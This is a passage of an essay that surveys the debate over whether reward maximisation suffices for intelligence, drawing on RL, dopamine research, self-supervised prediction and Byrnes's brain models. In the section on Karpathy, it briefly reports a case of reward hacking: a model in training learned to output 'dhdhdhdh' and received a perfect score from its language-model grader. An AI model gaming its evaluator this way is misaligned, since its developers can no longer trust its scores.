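None of these arguments depends on dopamine, and Precup's lecture does not mention it. Their biological support comes from how animals behave and what evolution produced. Sutton explained why in a conversation with the psychologist Stephen Hanson, AIhub's *What is AI?* (2021). Hanson thought the paper should have discussed how an agent builds an internal model of the world. Sutton answered that this belonged in another paper: "Reward is enough for the problem, in my eyes, not for the solution."

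He meant that reward specifies what an intelligent system has to achieve, and the system may use any means to achieve it. He said that, in terms of David Marr's three levels, RL describes what a system computes and why, but not how. The dopamine recordings are evidence about how a system computes, so they add little to the hypothesis even if they are right.

In a conversation about how learning feels, Hanson said that winning a research grant seemed to fill part of his brain with dopamine, which kept him writing proposals although most of them failed. Sutton replied that the grant was not itself a reward and only made Hanson realise that his life was going to be easier. In the TD equation, the reward r is 0 at that moment, so the error is almost entirely the rise in the value of Hanson's situation. Sutton concluded that "dopamine is not a reward, dopamine is the TD-error". This is stronger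 than the signal claim, which is only that dopamine carries something like a TD error.

The second edition of the standard RL textbook, by Sutton and Andrew Barto, also has a neuroscience chapter that is mainly about the dopamine findings. When the ACM announced the pair's Turing Award in March 2025, it said that RL algorithms provide "the best explanations for a wide range of findings" about dopamine in the human brain, although the most direct evidence, recordings from single cells, comes from monkeys and mice. The ACM did not use the work to argue that RL leads to general intelligence.

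Communications of the ACM reported that Sutton and Barto believe reinforcement learning will play a role in general intelligence, which is a much weaker claim than that maximising reward is enough for it. Sutton traces his interest in the field to learning about animals in his psychology courses, which "do things to get rewards", whereas the machine learning systems he read about in the 1970s mostly learned from examples.

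AlphaGo, the most famous achievement of reward learning, doesn't show that TD learning, the algorithm matched to dopamine, is powerful. Sutton pointed out in 2025 that AlphaGo did not use TD learning, since it waited for the final result of each game. He said that AlphaZero did use it, although AlphaZero's designers trained its value estimates on final results too. TD-Gammon, the backgammon program of the early 1990s, is a better example of what TD learning can do.

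### Is the claim too vague to test?

Herbert Roitblat, in TechTalks' *Building artificial intelligence* (2021), objected that the thesis sounds bold but is "so vague as to be almost meaningless". He complained that Silver and his co-authors offer no specific evidence and keep asserting that reward is enough because the solutions we observe are consistent with it. The reasoning in the squirrel example could be applied to any ability. If squirrels could sing, it would explain singing as a way to get nuts.

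Sutton's own remarks suggest that the reward-is-enough hypothesis is close to a definition. He told Hanson that intelligence is "the computational part of the ability to achieve goals", a definition he takes from the computer scientist John McCarthy. He also thinks goals are best expressed as reward, so anything with a general ability to maximise reward is intelligent "almost by definition". Such a definition gives researchers a single problem to work on, but it cannot be evidence that a particular way of building AI will work.

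The conjecture is not circular, because it could be false. RL agents in rich environments might learn some narrow trick and stop improving, or need more experience than anyone could ever give them. Still, the conjecture is difficult to test, because its supporters can blame any failure on an agent that was not powerful enough or an environment that was not rich enough. They give no estimate of how much experience or computing would be enough, which is what an engineer would most want to know. In her lecture, Precup asks whether anyone can maximise reward efficiently and answers that this is the challenge for RL researchers.

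### Can one number express several goals?

The paper assumes that reward is scalar, meaning a single number. Peter Vamplew and colleagues replied in *Scalar reward is not enough* that one number cannot adequately represent an agent's several goals, and that both natural and artificial intelligence need models of reward with multiple objectives.

A small example shows the difficulty. Suppose an animal needs both food and safety and has three ways to spend the day:

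| | Food | Safety |
|---|---|---|
| Forage in the open | 10 | 0 |
| Hide | 0 | 10 |
| Forage near cover | 4 | 4 |

The animal should forage near cover, since it will die without food or without safety. But no weighted average of the food and safety scores ranks this option first. If food has weight w and safety has weight 1 − w, then foraging in the open scores 10w, hiding scores 10(1 − w), and foraging near cover always scores 4. For any w, either foraging in the open or hiding scores at least 5.

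Making the score the smaller of the two totals solves the problem, because foraging near cover then gets 4 and the others get 0. The score is still a single number. But the reward for a mouthful of food now depends on how much food and safety the animal has already had, so the learner's description of its situation must include those totals. Animals probably do something like this, since food is worth more to a hungry animal than to a full one.

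Sutton's defence is less technical. He says people think of money, a big car, a nice house and good relationships as separate goals, but trade them off against one another because they can't have everything. He takes their skill at this as a sign that there is one underlying quantity. The argument belongs to an older idea of his, the reward hypothesis, which holds that all goals and purposes amount to maximising the expected total of one received signal. Precup set this hypothesis beside the 2021 paper in slides for McGill University (2022).

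The same slides point to research on what this sort of reward can express when it depends only on the current situation and action. It cannot express some ordinary wishes. Suppose the kitchen robot may put the plates in either the left or the right cupboard, as long as the bowls go in the other. The robot gets a separate reward for each placement, with no record of where it put the plates. Let the rewards be p for plates on the left, q for plates on the right, s for bowls on the left and t for bowls on the right. Both acceptable arrangements, p + t and q + s, should score more than both unacceptable ones, p + s and q + t. This is impossible because the two acceptable scores and the two unacceptable scores have the same total, p + q + s + t. The problem disappears if the robot remembers where the plates went.

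So a single number can express more than its critics sometimes suggest, as long as the learner's memory is good enough. But if the robot's owner decides that quiet matters more than cleanliness, a robot that stored only the combined value has to learn again from experience, while one that learned a separate value for each can combine them differently. Sutton does not claim to have settled the matter, but he told AIhub that he loves the simplicity of one number and will keep it as his "null hypothesis" for as long as he can.

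### Is it behaviourism again?

Behaviourism, the movement in psychology associated with B. F. Skinner, explained behaviour through rewards and punishments and avoided discussing what went on inside the mind. The paper reminded Hanson, who grew up on Skinner's work, of this movement. Behaviourism had particular trouble explaining language. In Hanson's example, a child says "we go to the store", the mother corrects it to "we went to the store", and the child says "we go" again. It is hard to find a reward in this exchange that would teach the child grammar, yet children do learn it.

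Sutton replied that RL researchers study the values, policies and models inside the learner, which the behaviourists refused to discuss. He admitted that he had never looked closely at the old controversy. His reply is right about method, but the child's grammar raises a problem about what drives learning, and an agent with values, policies and models could have the same problem if reward had to train all of them.

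Hanson also described an experiment from the 1970s. Rats that had learned to press a lever for food mostly ignored a bowl of free food in the same cage and kept pressing. They ate from the bowl when the experimenters locked the lever, but soon went back to check whether the lever was working again. Hanson took this to mean that reward is more complicated than food.

Sutton largely agreed. He thinks people value understanding the world separately from food and drink, which psychologists call intrinsic motivation, and in 2025 he said an AI's reward should probably include something for its increasing understanding of its environment. This makes the sufficiency claim more plausible, since a child might then learn grammar because understanding speech is rewarding. It also makes the claim less distinctive, because a reward for understanding is close to a separate objective for prediction. The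 disagreement with people who think prediction drives learning then becomes partly about words.

### Learning from experience

In 2025, Silver and Sutton wrote another paper together, arguing that AI was entering an era of experience. Systems would improve mainly by acting and seeing what happened, and the data this produced would eventually dwarf the human data behind current systems. Their example was AlphaProof, a DeepMind program that reached medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad. It began with about a hundred thousand formal proofs by human mathematicians, and its RL algorithm then generated a hundred million more. Most of the proofs therefore came from the program's own experience, but it did start from human work. Mathematics also suits RL unusually well because a computer can check whether a proof is correct, which makes the reward reliable and easy to obtain.

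Sutton was less willing to start from human data. In *Richard Sutton*, a podcast interview from September 2025, Dwarkesh Patel put to him the common view that a language model is a sensible starting point for later learning from experience. Sutton disagreed, arguing that a language model learns what a person would say rather than what will happen. He said it has no goal in the world, so nothing makes one reply better than another, and that it makes no sense to call its starting point knowledge when nothing can confirm or correct it.

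Patel objected that models which solve Olympiad problems seem to have the goal of getting the answer right. Sutton conceded that they can have a goal there, but thought mathematics was a special case, closer to planning than to learning about the physical world. This concession narrows Sutton's objection, which applies to models trained only to predict text and much less to those later trained on tasks with checkable results.

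Sutton bases his positive argument on animals. He says supervised learning does not happen in nature, because nobody gives an animal examples of how its muscles should twitch. A teacher can tell a pupil that the capital of France is Paris, but the pupil has to find out alone which mouth movements produce the word. He thinks anyone who understood a squirrel would be "almost all the way there" to understanding human intelligence, with language as a thin layer on top.

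Patel replied by citing Joseph Henrich, an anthropologist who studies how culture accumulates. Hunting a seal in the Arctic takes a long series of steps that no individual could work out alone, so the young have to imitate their elders. Sutton accepted this account but called imitation "a small thing on top" of trial and error and prediction. The argument about muscles is a good one, and animals probably do learn most things without a teacher. But it is an argument only against supervised learning, and Sutton names prediction as one of the basic ways in which animals learn. Squirrels are also a strange choice for studying the abilities that people have and squirrels lack, which include most of what people want from a general AI.

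By 2026 Sutton, or at least his company, had softened a little. He told Sequoia Capital that fluent use of language might be 20 or 25% of intelligence, which is a guess. His former student Khurram Javed said in the same interview that training a model in advance is fine, and that the disagreement is about what happens afterwards, when current models stop changing their weights (the adjustable connections that hold what they have learned). Javed mentioned people who cannot walk because they have lost the sense of where their limbs are, and who learn to walk again over two or three years by watching their feet. A model with fixed weights could not do that. Sutton also said that animal learning inspires his work but does not constrain it, and he did not mention dopamine.

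Constantin (2026), in *Richard Sutton leaves Carmack to start his own AI lab*, reported in July that Sutton had left Keen Technologies, the company of the games programmer John Carmack. He founded Oak Lab with Javed. According to Nichols (2026), in *AI pioneer Richard Sutton founds new research lab*, they hope one day to build an agent with a trillion parameters that runs on 20 watts, roughly the power a human brain uses. Javed admits that just storing that many parameters would take more than 20 watts with today's memory chips.

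Silver's company, Ineffable Intelligence, is in London and has much more money. In June it chose Google Cloud to supply the computing for what it calls "superlearners" (Adshead, 2026, *Ineffable Intelligence strikes Google Cloud deal for Vera Rubin GPU power*). By September it was valued at $5 billion and had named six new cofounders, several of them from Google DeepMind. Kahn (2026), in *Ineffable Intelligence adds six "cofounders"*, describes its aim as superintelligence, by the methods that DeepMind used for its game-playing programs. This is about as direct a test of the 2021 conjecture as anyone is likely to pay for. The valuation shows that investors think the test is worth running, but it does not show that the conjecture is true.

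### Is reward too thin a signal?

People often object that reward is too rare to teach an agent much. Someone who starts a company, for example, may wait ten years for the payoff. In reply to Patel, Sutton pointed to TD learning as the answer. A good move in chess raises the estimated chance of winning long before the game ends. In the same way, each sign of progress with the company raises the estimate of eventual success, and that rise rewards the steps that led to it. This answers the problem of delay well, and it is where the algorithm found in the dopamine recordings does help the sufficiency claim.

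The dopamine finding does not address how much information reward provides. The prediction error is a single number, however often it arrives, while a person starting a new job learns a great deal about clients, colleagues and how things are done. Patel asked whether TD learning could handle that much information. He also passed on the philosopher Toby Ord's doubt that reward may provide so little information that a system can learn only one thing at a time from it. Ord's doubt concerned MuZero, a DeepMind program that learned to play Atari games, chess and Go but had to be trained separately for each.

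Sutton answered that MuZero's designers had never tried to build one agent for all the games. He said the idea is general because a person has just one world, in which chess and Atari are different situations. But he agreed that RL had not yet shown the required transfer between situations, and claimed that the rest of deep learning had not either.

On the amount of information, Sutton gave up the idea that all learning has to come from reward. "We don't just learn from the reward," he said. "We learn from all the data." He divides an agent into four parts: a policy, a value function, a perception system that works out what situation the agent is in, and a model of the world that predicts the consequences of actions. TD learning trains the value function, and changes in value then adjust the policy. The world model, in his words, is "not learned from reward", because the agent acts, sees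 what happens and learns from everything it senses. Reward is a small but crucial part of what the model has to predict.

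## The case that prediction does most of the learning

Researchers who think reward teaches rather little also start from Sutton's view that an agent learns its world model from everything it senses. They don't need to dispute the dopamine recordings. Even if dopamine carries a perfect TD error, most of what adults know, such as how objects fall or what a sentence means, might come from predicting what they will sense next. Experiments on animals that learn without reward bear directly on this, but the best-known arguments are about how much information each kind of learning supplies.

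### LeCun's cake

Yann LeCun, then head of AI research at Facebook, made the best-known version of this argument at a machine learning conference in 2016. Synced's *Yann LeCun Cake Analogy 2.0* (2019) quotes him as saying that if intelligence is a cake, most of it is unsupervised learning, the icing is supervised learning and the cherry is reinforcement learning. By unsupervised learning he meant what is now usually called self-supervised learning, and he switched to that term in 2019.

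The proportions come from rough estimates of how many bits a learner has to predict in each example (one bit answers one yes-or-no question). In the slides *A Path to AI*, LeCun (2017) estimates a few bits for some examples in pure RL, because the reward is one number that arrives occasionally. The estimate for supervised learning is 10 to 10,000 bits per example, for a category or a few numbers that people supply, and the estimate for predicting the next frames of a video is millions. LeCun argues that the more a machine has to predict, the larger it can be and the fewer examples it needs. The label "dog" corrects a network on one point, while the next frame of a video can correct it on where the dog is, how it moves and what was behind it.

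LeCun added that this was "not a jab at RL", which his own laboratory also worked on, though he thought model-free RL worked in games and not really in the real world. RL researchers at DeepMind replied with a picture of a cake covered in cherries. Pieter Abbeel of Berkeley showed the picture in a 2017 talk and offered hindsight experience replay as an example. If a robot tries to push a block to one spot and it ends up at another, the algorithm also trains on the attempt as if the second spot had been the goal, so a failure that would have earned no reward now produces one.

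Abbeel's reply is partly fair. LeCun's "once in a while" also understates how often TD learning gets feedback, since it produces an error at every step. But the extra information in Abbeel's method comes from the record of what happened, the same source self-supervised learning uses.

### Synapses and seconds

Geoffrey Hinton had been making a similar argument since the late 1970s, and LeCun quoted a 2014 version in his slides. The brain has about 10¹⁴ synapses, the adjustable connections between nerve cells, and a person lives for about 10⁹ seconds (32 years, a low round figure). That is 10⁵ synapses for every second of life. Hinton concluded that the brain must do a lot of unsupervised learning, because only the senses could supply that many constraints per second.

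*LeCun at RAISE* (French Tech Journal, 2026) reports LeCun's estimate that about 10¹⁴ bytes of data reach a child's visual cortex in the first four years, or about 5.5 × 10¹¹ bits a day. A generous estimate for reward assumes that dopamine cells deliver a new error every second for 16 waking hours and that each error takes one of eight distinguishable values, or 3 bits. That comes to about 1.7 × 10⁵ bits a day.

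| | Bits per day | Bits in 10⁹ seconds of life | Bits per synapse |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reward prediction errors | 1.7 × 10⁵ | 2 × 10⁹ | 0.00002 |
| Visual input | 5.5 × 10¹¹ | 6 × 10¹⁵ | 60 |

Vision supplies about three million times as much information as a single dopamine signal. Even if the distributional code found in mice carried a thousand completely independent signals, vision would still supply about three thousand times as much.

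Hinton (2005), in *What kind of a graphical model is the brain?*, argues that setting most of the synapses before birth would give evolution the same problem as reward, because fitness is also a single number. He bets that evolution's main contribution was a learning algorithm that can use much richer signals. The size of the genome supports him, since about 3 billion letters, each holding at most 2 bits, are far too few to specify 10¹⁴ connections one by one.

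Learning from a single number also requires a way to work out how each connection's weight should change. Hinton (2006), in *To Recognize Shapes, First Learn to Generate Images*, calls it "hopelessly inefficient" for a large network to change its weights at random and keep the changes that raise its overall score. If many weights change at once, the score doesn't show which changes helped. Backpropagation, the standard method for training neural networks, calculates a separate correction for each weight. Programs like DQN use it to turn a TD error into these corrections, so learning from a single number need not be as inefficient as random change. But backpropagation can't add information about the world that the TD error lacks.

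Hinton also trained a network to model images of handwritten digits without labels, then used labels to make small adjustments. A label with ten possible values carries at most 3.3 bits, while each image has 784 pixels. The network misread about 1.12% of new digits, compared with 1.6% for the best published result from backpropagation without the first stage. The improvement was modest, and within a few years other researchers found that networks with enough labelled images did well without the first stage. Language models, which learn mostly by predicting text, later became much stronger evidence for Hinton's side.

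### Bits received and bits learned

The arithmetic is good evidence that reward alone could not specify every connection in the brain. It is weaker evidence about how much a learner gains from prediction, because a learner does not learn every bit it receives. What we see changes little from one moment to the next, and much of what does change is detail, such as the flicker of leaves, that nobody can predict or needs to remember. LeCun himself describes the millions of bits as "unreliable" in his slides.

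In the October 2025 interview *Andrej Karpathy — AGI is still a decade away*, Patel estimated how much of its training data a language model keeps. Meta's Llama 3 trained on about 15 trillion tokens (words or pieces of words), and its 70-billion-weight version can store only about 0.07 bits per token. Each token is one of about 128,000 possibilities and takes 17 bits to write down, so the model keeps at most about one bit in 240. If a brain kept a similar fraction of what it sees, vision would still supply far more information than reward, but nobody knows what fraction a brain keeps.

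The arithmetic also depends on a learner needing roughly as many constraints as connections. Hinton himself described a counterexample in a conversation with Stephen Hanson published by AIhub. He counted each eye movement to a new point as one training example, which gives a person about 10 billion examples in a lifetime and at least 10,000 synapses per example. At the same ratio, a digit-reading network trained on 60,000 examples would have about half a billion weights. He trained one and it worked, although the labels contained only about 200,000 bits in total.

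A small signal can also determine what a learner uses its capacity for. A student who picks one of eight degree courses makes a 3-bit decision that determines the subject of several years of reading. Reward could similarly influence where an animal goes and what it looks at, even if prediction did all the learning once it got there. Counting bits would then greatly underestimate the effect of reward.

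### Three kinds of learning in one brain

Kenji Doya's *What are the computations of the cerebellum, the basal ganglia* (1999) accepted the dopamine finding but gave reward a limited role. It proposed a division of labour in which these brain structures differ in how they learn, whereas neuroscientists had usually distinguished them by purpose, such as movement or perception.

| Structure | Kind of learning | Teaching signal | Main job |
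|---|---|---|---|
| Cerebral cortex | Unsupervised | None beyond the input | Represent the current situation |
| Basal ganglia, which include the striatum | Reinforcement | TD error, carried by dopamine | Judge situations and select actions |
| Cerebellum | Supervised | A separate error for each output | Predict consequences and store practised skills |

The theory fits the anatomy of the cerebellum especially well. Each of its main output cells, the Purkinje cells, receives about 200,000 ordinary inputs and a single "climbing fibre", whose signals follow errors such as an image slipping across the retina. In the cortex, what a cell responds to depends heavily on what the animal has seen, and connections strengthen when the cells on both sides are active together, without needing an error signal.

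Doya also explained how the parts could cooperate. The cortex represents the situation, the cerebellum predicts what would follow from a possible action, and the basal ganglia score the result:

δ* = expected reward + γV(predicted situation) − V(current situation)

This is the TD error computed with an imagined next situation. On this account, dopamine might help an animal compare plans before acting, as well as learn from the outcome afterwards.

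Doya's scheme classifies kinds of learning and doesn't measure how much of each the brain does. But the cortex makes up about four fifths of the human brain by weight, so if it learns without reward, reward probably drives a minority of the brain's learning. The claim that the cortex learns without reward is also the least secure part of the scheme. Dopamine cells send fibres to the frontal cortex as well, and connections that strengthen with joint activity could still depend on dopamine to do so. The supervised account of the cerebellum has also become less clear-cut. *Prediction signals in the cerebellum*, a later review, calls it the classical view and leaves open whether different regions learn by different mechanisms.

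In *Efficient reinforcement learning*, Kawato and Samejima accept that the TD error is important in both theory and experiment, but they think plain RL is "much too slow" to be a plausible model of the brain and that how the brain computes the error remains an enigma. Kawato is not hostile to the approach, since he directed the project in which Doya wrote the 1999 paper.

### Reward as a kind of expectation

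Predictive coding is a theory of how the cortex might learn by prediction. Each level of the cortex sends the level below a prediction of its activity, and the lower level sends back only the mismatch. The connections then change to make the mismatch smaller. These errors differ from a reward prediction error because there are many of them, each about a particular feature of the input, and none indicates whether anything was good or bad. The basic theory gives reward no special status and treats the taste of juice as one more thing to predict.

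Neuroscientist Karl Friston's free-energy principle extends this to action. In this theory, an animal has a model that gives a probability to everything it might sense, and less probable sensations are more surprising. Free energy is never lower than the surprise and would be easier for the animal to calculate. The animal can reduce it by improving its predictions or by acting to make them come true. A thirsty animal, for example, expects to have water, so it drinks to make that prediction come true.

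Reward then becomes a kind of expectation. Suppose an outcome's probability is proportional to e raised to the power of its reward. If juice has reward 1 and no juice has reward 0, their probabilities are 0.73 and 0.27. Surprise, the negative natural logarithm of probability, is 0.31 for juice and 1.31 for no juice. These differ by exactly 1, as the rewards do, so an animal that avoids surprise makes the same choice as one that seeks reward.

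Critics have asked why such an animal would not sit in a dark, silent room, where nothing surprising ever happens. Defenders answer that animals innately expect things like food and warmth, so an empty room soon becomes very surprising. This is a reasonable answer, but it means the theory still needs something to specify what the animal is after. Innate expectations do this in place of a separate reward function like the one in RL. Friston and his colleagues have also proposed that dopamine signals how confident the brain is in its predictions, so they accept the recordings but not the usual interpretation of them.

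### Where LeCun puts reward

In *A Path Towards Autonomous Machine Intelligence* (2022), LeCun described an agent whose world model learns by self-supervised prediction. Reward is handled by a separate cost module, which produces a number for how bad a situation is, so a low cost is the same as a high reward. One part of the module, the intrinsic cost, is innate and fixed, and corresponds to things like pain and hunger. The other part, the critic, learns to predict the intrinsic cost that will follow from a situation. To act, the agent imagines a sequence of actions, predicts the results with the world model and adjusts the sequence to minimize the total cost.

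The critic is a value function with the sign reversed, and a signal like the one in the dopamine recordings could train it. LeCun's agent therefore has nearly the same parts as Sutton's, and the 2017 slides credit Sutton's 1991 program with the idea of trying things in one's head before acting. The main difference is that LeCun wants a system to learn mostly by watching, so that it needs few actions in the real world, while Sutton wants it to learn from its own actions throughout.

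The design's cost module also supplies a principle for choosing actions, which answers Silver and Sutton's objection that prediction gives none. Reward, the cherry in the analogy, gives this agent little information about the world but determines everything it tries to do.

LeCun still holds this view, but he has become more particular about what a system should predict. In LeCun and Manyika (2026), *Learning Abstractions*, he says he worked on video prediction for years and was surprised that prediction succeeded first with text. A model can give a probability to every possible next word, but nobody knows how to do this for every possible next video frame. His alternative, the joint-embedding predictive architecture (JEPA), learns an abstract summary of the input and predicts only the summary. He compares it to the gas law, which predicts pressure from temperature and volume and ignores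 the individual molecules. His early count of millions of bits per example now seems less important, because a JEPA system is supposed to throw most of them away.

He has left Meta (formerly Facebook) and co-founded AMI Labs in Paris to build such systems. In a lecture reported by Brown University (2026), he said that acting without being able to predict the consequences "might be dangerous". At the RAISE Summit he accepted that language models can write code and pass the bar exam, but called them "completely useless" for signals such as video and industrial sensor data. So he regards language models, the greatest success of self-supervised learning, as a detour, which is awkward for anyone who wants to cite both his cake analogy and his current views.

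### Karpathy's straw

Andrej Karpathy, a founding member of OpenAI, made a stronger claim about people than LeCun did. He told Patel in the October 2025 interview that "humans don't really use RL, roughly speaking". He allowed an exception for motor skills like throwing a ball through a hoop, but not for intelligent tasks like solving problems.

Karpathy objects to how RL assigns credit. A language model might try a maths problem a hundred times and get the right answer in three. Training makes every step in those three attempts more likely, including the mistaken ones. Karpathy called this "sucking supervision through a straw", because a minute of work yields one number, which the algorithm applies to everything the model did. A person who solved the problem would look back and work out which parts had gone well.

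He also described a failed project he had worked on at OpenAI, which tried to train an agent to use web pages with a keyboard and mouse. It failed because random clicking almost never earned a reward. Agents of this kind now work, but developers build them on language models that have already learned from text. Computers have also improved, so the comparison isn't clean, but it does suggest that reward becomes much more useful after a model has learned by prediction.

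Sutton had given Patel the RL side's answer a few weeks earlier, which is to use TD learning to assign credit step by step. This is a good reply to the maths example, where the fault is waiting for the final answer and then crediting every step equally. But it requires reliable estimates of how well a half-finished solution is going. Karpathy said that laboratories often get these estimates from another language model, and described a case in which the model in training learned to write "dhdhdhdh" and received a perfect score.

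Karpathy (2025), in *Animals vs Ghosts*, had already said that he did not find Sutton's answer very compelling. He also disputed Sutton's appeal to animals, arguing that a zebra could not run after its mother within minutes of birth if it started by twitching its muscles at random. He concluded that evolution gives animals a powerful starting point and that predicting internet text is "our crappy evolution", a practical substitute. Karpathy largely agreed with Patel's objection that the genome is too small to hold the brain's connections and must mostly hold a way of learning them, a view close to Hinton's.

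In the same post, Karpathy wrote that when someone studies a worked solution and then tries the problem, the nearest equivalent in a language model is RL, with a reward of 1 for a correct answer. This fits badly with his later claim about people. His objection is probably best read as one to how laboratories were using RL in 2025, more than to the idea that people learn from reward.

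## The case for a learned world model steered by innate rewards

LeCun's agent learns about the world by prediction, and a small innate cost module determines what it tries to do. Some researchers think the brain works in roughly this way, but with a far more elaborate innate part. They see TD learning as a minor part of what AI could take from the brain, and think the main lesson is in the brain's reward function. Evolution has been adjusting that function for hundreds of millions of years, whereas AI researchers usually write theirs in a few lines of code.

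### Many cost functions

Marblestone, Wayne and Kording (2016) put forward an early version of this position in *Towards an integration of deep learning and neuroscience*. A cost function scores how badly a network is doing its job, and learning lowers the score. Engineers often train a whole network on one cost function. Marblestone and colleagues hypothesise that the brain has many, which differ between brain areas and change as the animal grows up, and that the areas they train already have structures suited to different jobs.

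They agree with Hinton and LeCun that the senses supply a huge amount of data to learn from, but see no reason why a general-purpose predictor would learn the particular things an animal needs in the order it needs them. The indigo bunting, a migratory songbird, memorises the pattern of the night sky long before it leaves the nest, and later navigates by it. Stars are a small and dull part of what a nestling sees, so something innate presumably makes it learn them.

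A crude innate signal can also train something better than itself. Marblestone and colleagues describe a computer model by Shimon Ullman and others that learns to recognise hands without labelled pictures. A simple built-in detector picks out cases where one thing sets another moving, and the mover is often a hand. These examples train a second detector that recognises hands by their appearance and a third that recognises them by their position on the body. Because the three use different cues, they can correct one another, and together they do better than the original. The model then learns where people are looking, using the assumption that faces tend to turn towards hands. At the time, psychologists were still testing whether infants learn this way.

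In the journal version, *Toward an Integration of Deep Learning and Neuroscience*, Marblestone and his co-authors accept that the striatum seems to learn by some form of TD. They suggest that the brain reuses the same machinery to train local networks on their own internal signals. They also suggest that evolution separated the learning algorithm from the cost functions, much as engineers keep backpropagation and change the cost function for each new task. An improvement to the algorithm would then help the whole cortex, while a change to one area's cost function wouldn't affect the others. The argument for this design is attractive, but it isn't evidence that brains have it. The three acknowledge that the biological nature of the separation, "if any exists", is an open question.

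### A part that learns and a part that steers

Steven Byrnes, a physicist who moved into AI safety research, has developed the idea much further in a long series of posts. In *Two subsystems*, Byrnes (2026) divides the brain according to whether each part learns from scratch. In his sense, a part learns from scratch if its output is useless to the animal at first and becomes useful only through learning, like a neural network that starts with random weights.

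Byrnes puts the cortex, hippocampus, striatum, amygdala and cerebellum in the learning subsystem, which makes up more than 90% of the human brain by volume. The rest, mainly the hypothalamus and brainstem, is the steering subsystem. It consists mostly of innate reactions, which he compares to the rules in tax software that attach a certain form if the customer lives in Texas. For example, a cold animal gets goosebumps, and a hungry one becomes less fertile and less sensitive to pain, and finds food more rewarding.

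The steering subsystem also sends training signals, including reward, to the learning subsystem. Byrnes thinks these signals are the main reason people and squirrels learn such different things with a broadly similar cortex. Silver and colleagues gave their imaginary squirrel one reward, satiation, and left it to discover that burying nuts helps. In Byrnes's deliberately simplified version, the squirrel's brainstem rewards burying nuts in the autumn, and a person's brainstem rewards high social status.

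Each subsystem does its own sensory processing. A mouse runs from a dark shape expanding overhead, which is often a bird. Byrnes argues that genes can't attach this reaction to the visual cortex, because the cortex learns its patterns during life and no gene can specify in advance which cells will represent birds. The detector has to be somewhere more fixed, and he places it in the brainstem, which has its own visual area, the superior colliculus.

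The same reasoning creates the model's main difficulty. People care about debt, popularity and the respect of colleagues. If genes can't specify which cells will represent a bird, they certainly can't specify which will represent debt. Yet thoughts about debt are unpleasant, and on this model the unpleasantness ultimately depends on hardwired circuits that don't represent money.

### Why a songbird needs two rewards

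*Reward Is Not Enough* (2021), Byrnes's reply to Silver and colleagues, illustrates the difficulty with birdsong. Suppose an engineer is designing a young bird's brain and has built a circuit that rates how good a song sounds. The obvious rule is to give more reward for a better song, which would teach the bird which sounds to make. But the bird must also decide whether to practise or look for food. Under this rule, a bad singer would find practice unrewarding and might give it up, even though it needs more practice.

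Rewarding improvement instead of quality doesn't help, because a bird that improved slowly would still get little reward for practising. Ideally the bird would want to be a good singer, as a person might want to get out of debt. But its genes would then have to pick out that thought from everything the bird might come to think, and Byrnes doubts that most birds are capable of having it.

Byrnes's solution is to give two circuits different rewards. The circuit that controls the notes gets more reward the better the song sounds, while the circuit that chooses between activities gets more reward for practising the worse it sounds. He believes that evolution found this solution, citing Michale Fee and Jesse Goldberg's research on zebra finches. The example is a good argument against a single reward, but it avoids the problem of learned concepts, since neither circuit needs a concept of singing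 well.

In another of Byrnes's examples, a camper wakes to a scuttling noise and sees a huge spider running towards him. If bad experiences altered connections throughout the brain to make such experiences less likely to recur, he would become less keen on camping, which is reasonable. But he would also become less likely to open his eyes when he heard scuttling, and worse at recognising spiders. Byrnes concludes that the main reward signal must not train perception, and that the early stages of perception probably learn by prediction alone. Sutton could accept most of this, since he says that an agent learns its world model from everything it senses.

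Byrnes is unsure how much he disagrees with Silver and colleagues. If "reward" includes evolution's selection for reproduction, he thinks their claim is trivially true, because that process produced people. If it means learning from dopamine within one lifetime, he thinks the claim is mostly false of animals, whose brains also learn by prediction, by supervised learning and from extra reward signals. Silver and colleagues might answer that an agent with all these parts is still an RL agent. Byrnes would accept that, but he says the paper and its title didn't give him that impression.

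### Thought assessors

Byrnes proposes that circuits he calls thought assessors solve the problem of concepts. He thinks there are hundreds or thousands of them, mostly in the striatum and related structures. Each one takes input from all over the cortex and learns to predict a single signal in the steering subsystem, such as goosebumps, crying or a sweet taste. Learning strengthens the inputs that improve the prediction.

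Suppose someone thinks about eating a sweet on the table. The thought is a pattern of activity in the cortex. The assessor for sweetness has learned that similar patterns come shortly before a sweet taste, so it responds even though the person hasn't tasted anything. Other assessors respond at the same time, and Byrnes compares their combined predictions to a scorecard. The steering subsystem combines the scorecard with its own information about things like hunger and pain to produce an overall judgement of the thought, which he calls its valence. A thought with positive valence stays in mind and can lead to action, while one with negative valence disappears and the cortex produces another. Whatever happens next corrects the assessors' predictions.

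Genes therefore only have to specify which innate signals the assessors should predict. Learning connects concepts to those signals, so genes don't have to refer to the concept of a sweet.

Adam Marblestone, the lead author of the 2016 paper, uses laughter to illustrate this in a 2025 essay for Asterisk. Byrnes thinks that circuits in the hypothalamus produce laughter when an animal detects a little danger but is basically safe, as when someone tickles a baby. An assessor learns to predict those moments. Because it can use anything in the cortex, it can gradually learn to respond to social awkwardness or a surprising remark, which no innate circuit could recognise.

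Byrnes also uses the model to explain an experiment in which rats learned that a cue came before an unpleasantly salty liquid. The experimenters then made the rats short of salt. The cue became attractive immediately, before the rats had tasted the liquid in their new state, whereas a single stored value for the cue would still have been negative. Byrnes's explanation is that one assessor predicts a salty taste, and the steering subsystem overrules the learned valence because the body now needs salt. But an animal that planned with a learned model could behave the same way, so the experiment is better evidence against relying on one stored value than for these particular circuits.

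### Several dopamine signals and a different kind of TD

If different circuits need different training signals, dopamine cells shouldn't all send the same error. In *Big picture of phasic dopamine* (2021), Byrnes proposed three kinds of dopamine signal and compared them to what a teacher might write on a multiple-choice test.

| Dopamine signal | Circuits it trains | On the test |
|---|---|---|
| Prediction error for overall reward | Those that choose between activities, such as going out in the rain or staying in | One grade for the whole test |
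| Prediction error for a local reward | Those that do a single job, such as controlling the notes of a song | A grade for each page |
| Supervised error | Those that trigger innate reactions, such as flinching | The right answer to each question |

An animal can learn when to flinch through supervised learning because the right answer becomes available afterwards. If something hits the animal on the head, its brainstem can use the blow as a signal that it should have flinched a moment earlier. A local reward is less noisy because a circuit that did its job well isn't penalized for mistakes made elsewhere.

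In January 2023 Byrnes added a warning that this post has important errors. He has since said that practically all of its anatomy is at least partly wrong, although he mostly stands by his reasons for expecting several signals. Those reasons explain why several signals would be useful, but recordings are needed to establish whether mammals' dopamine cells vary in this way. Some recordings show cells that don't fit a single prediction error.

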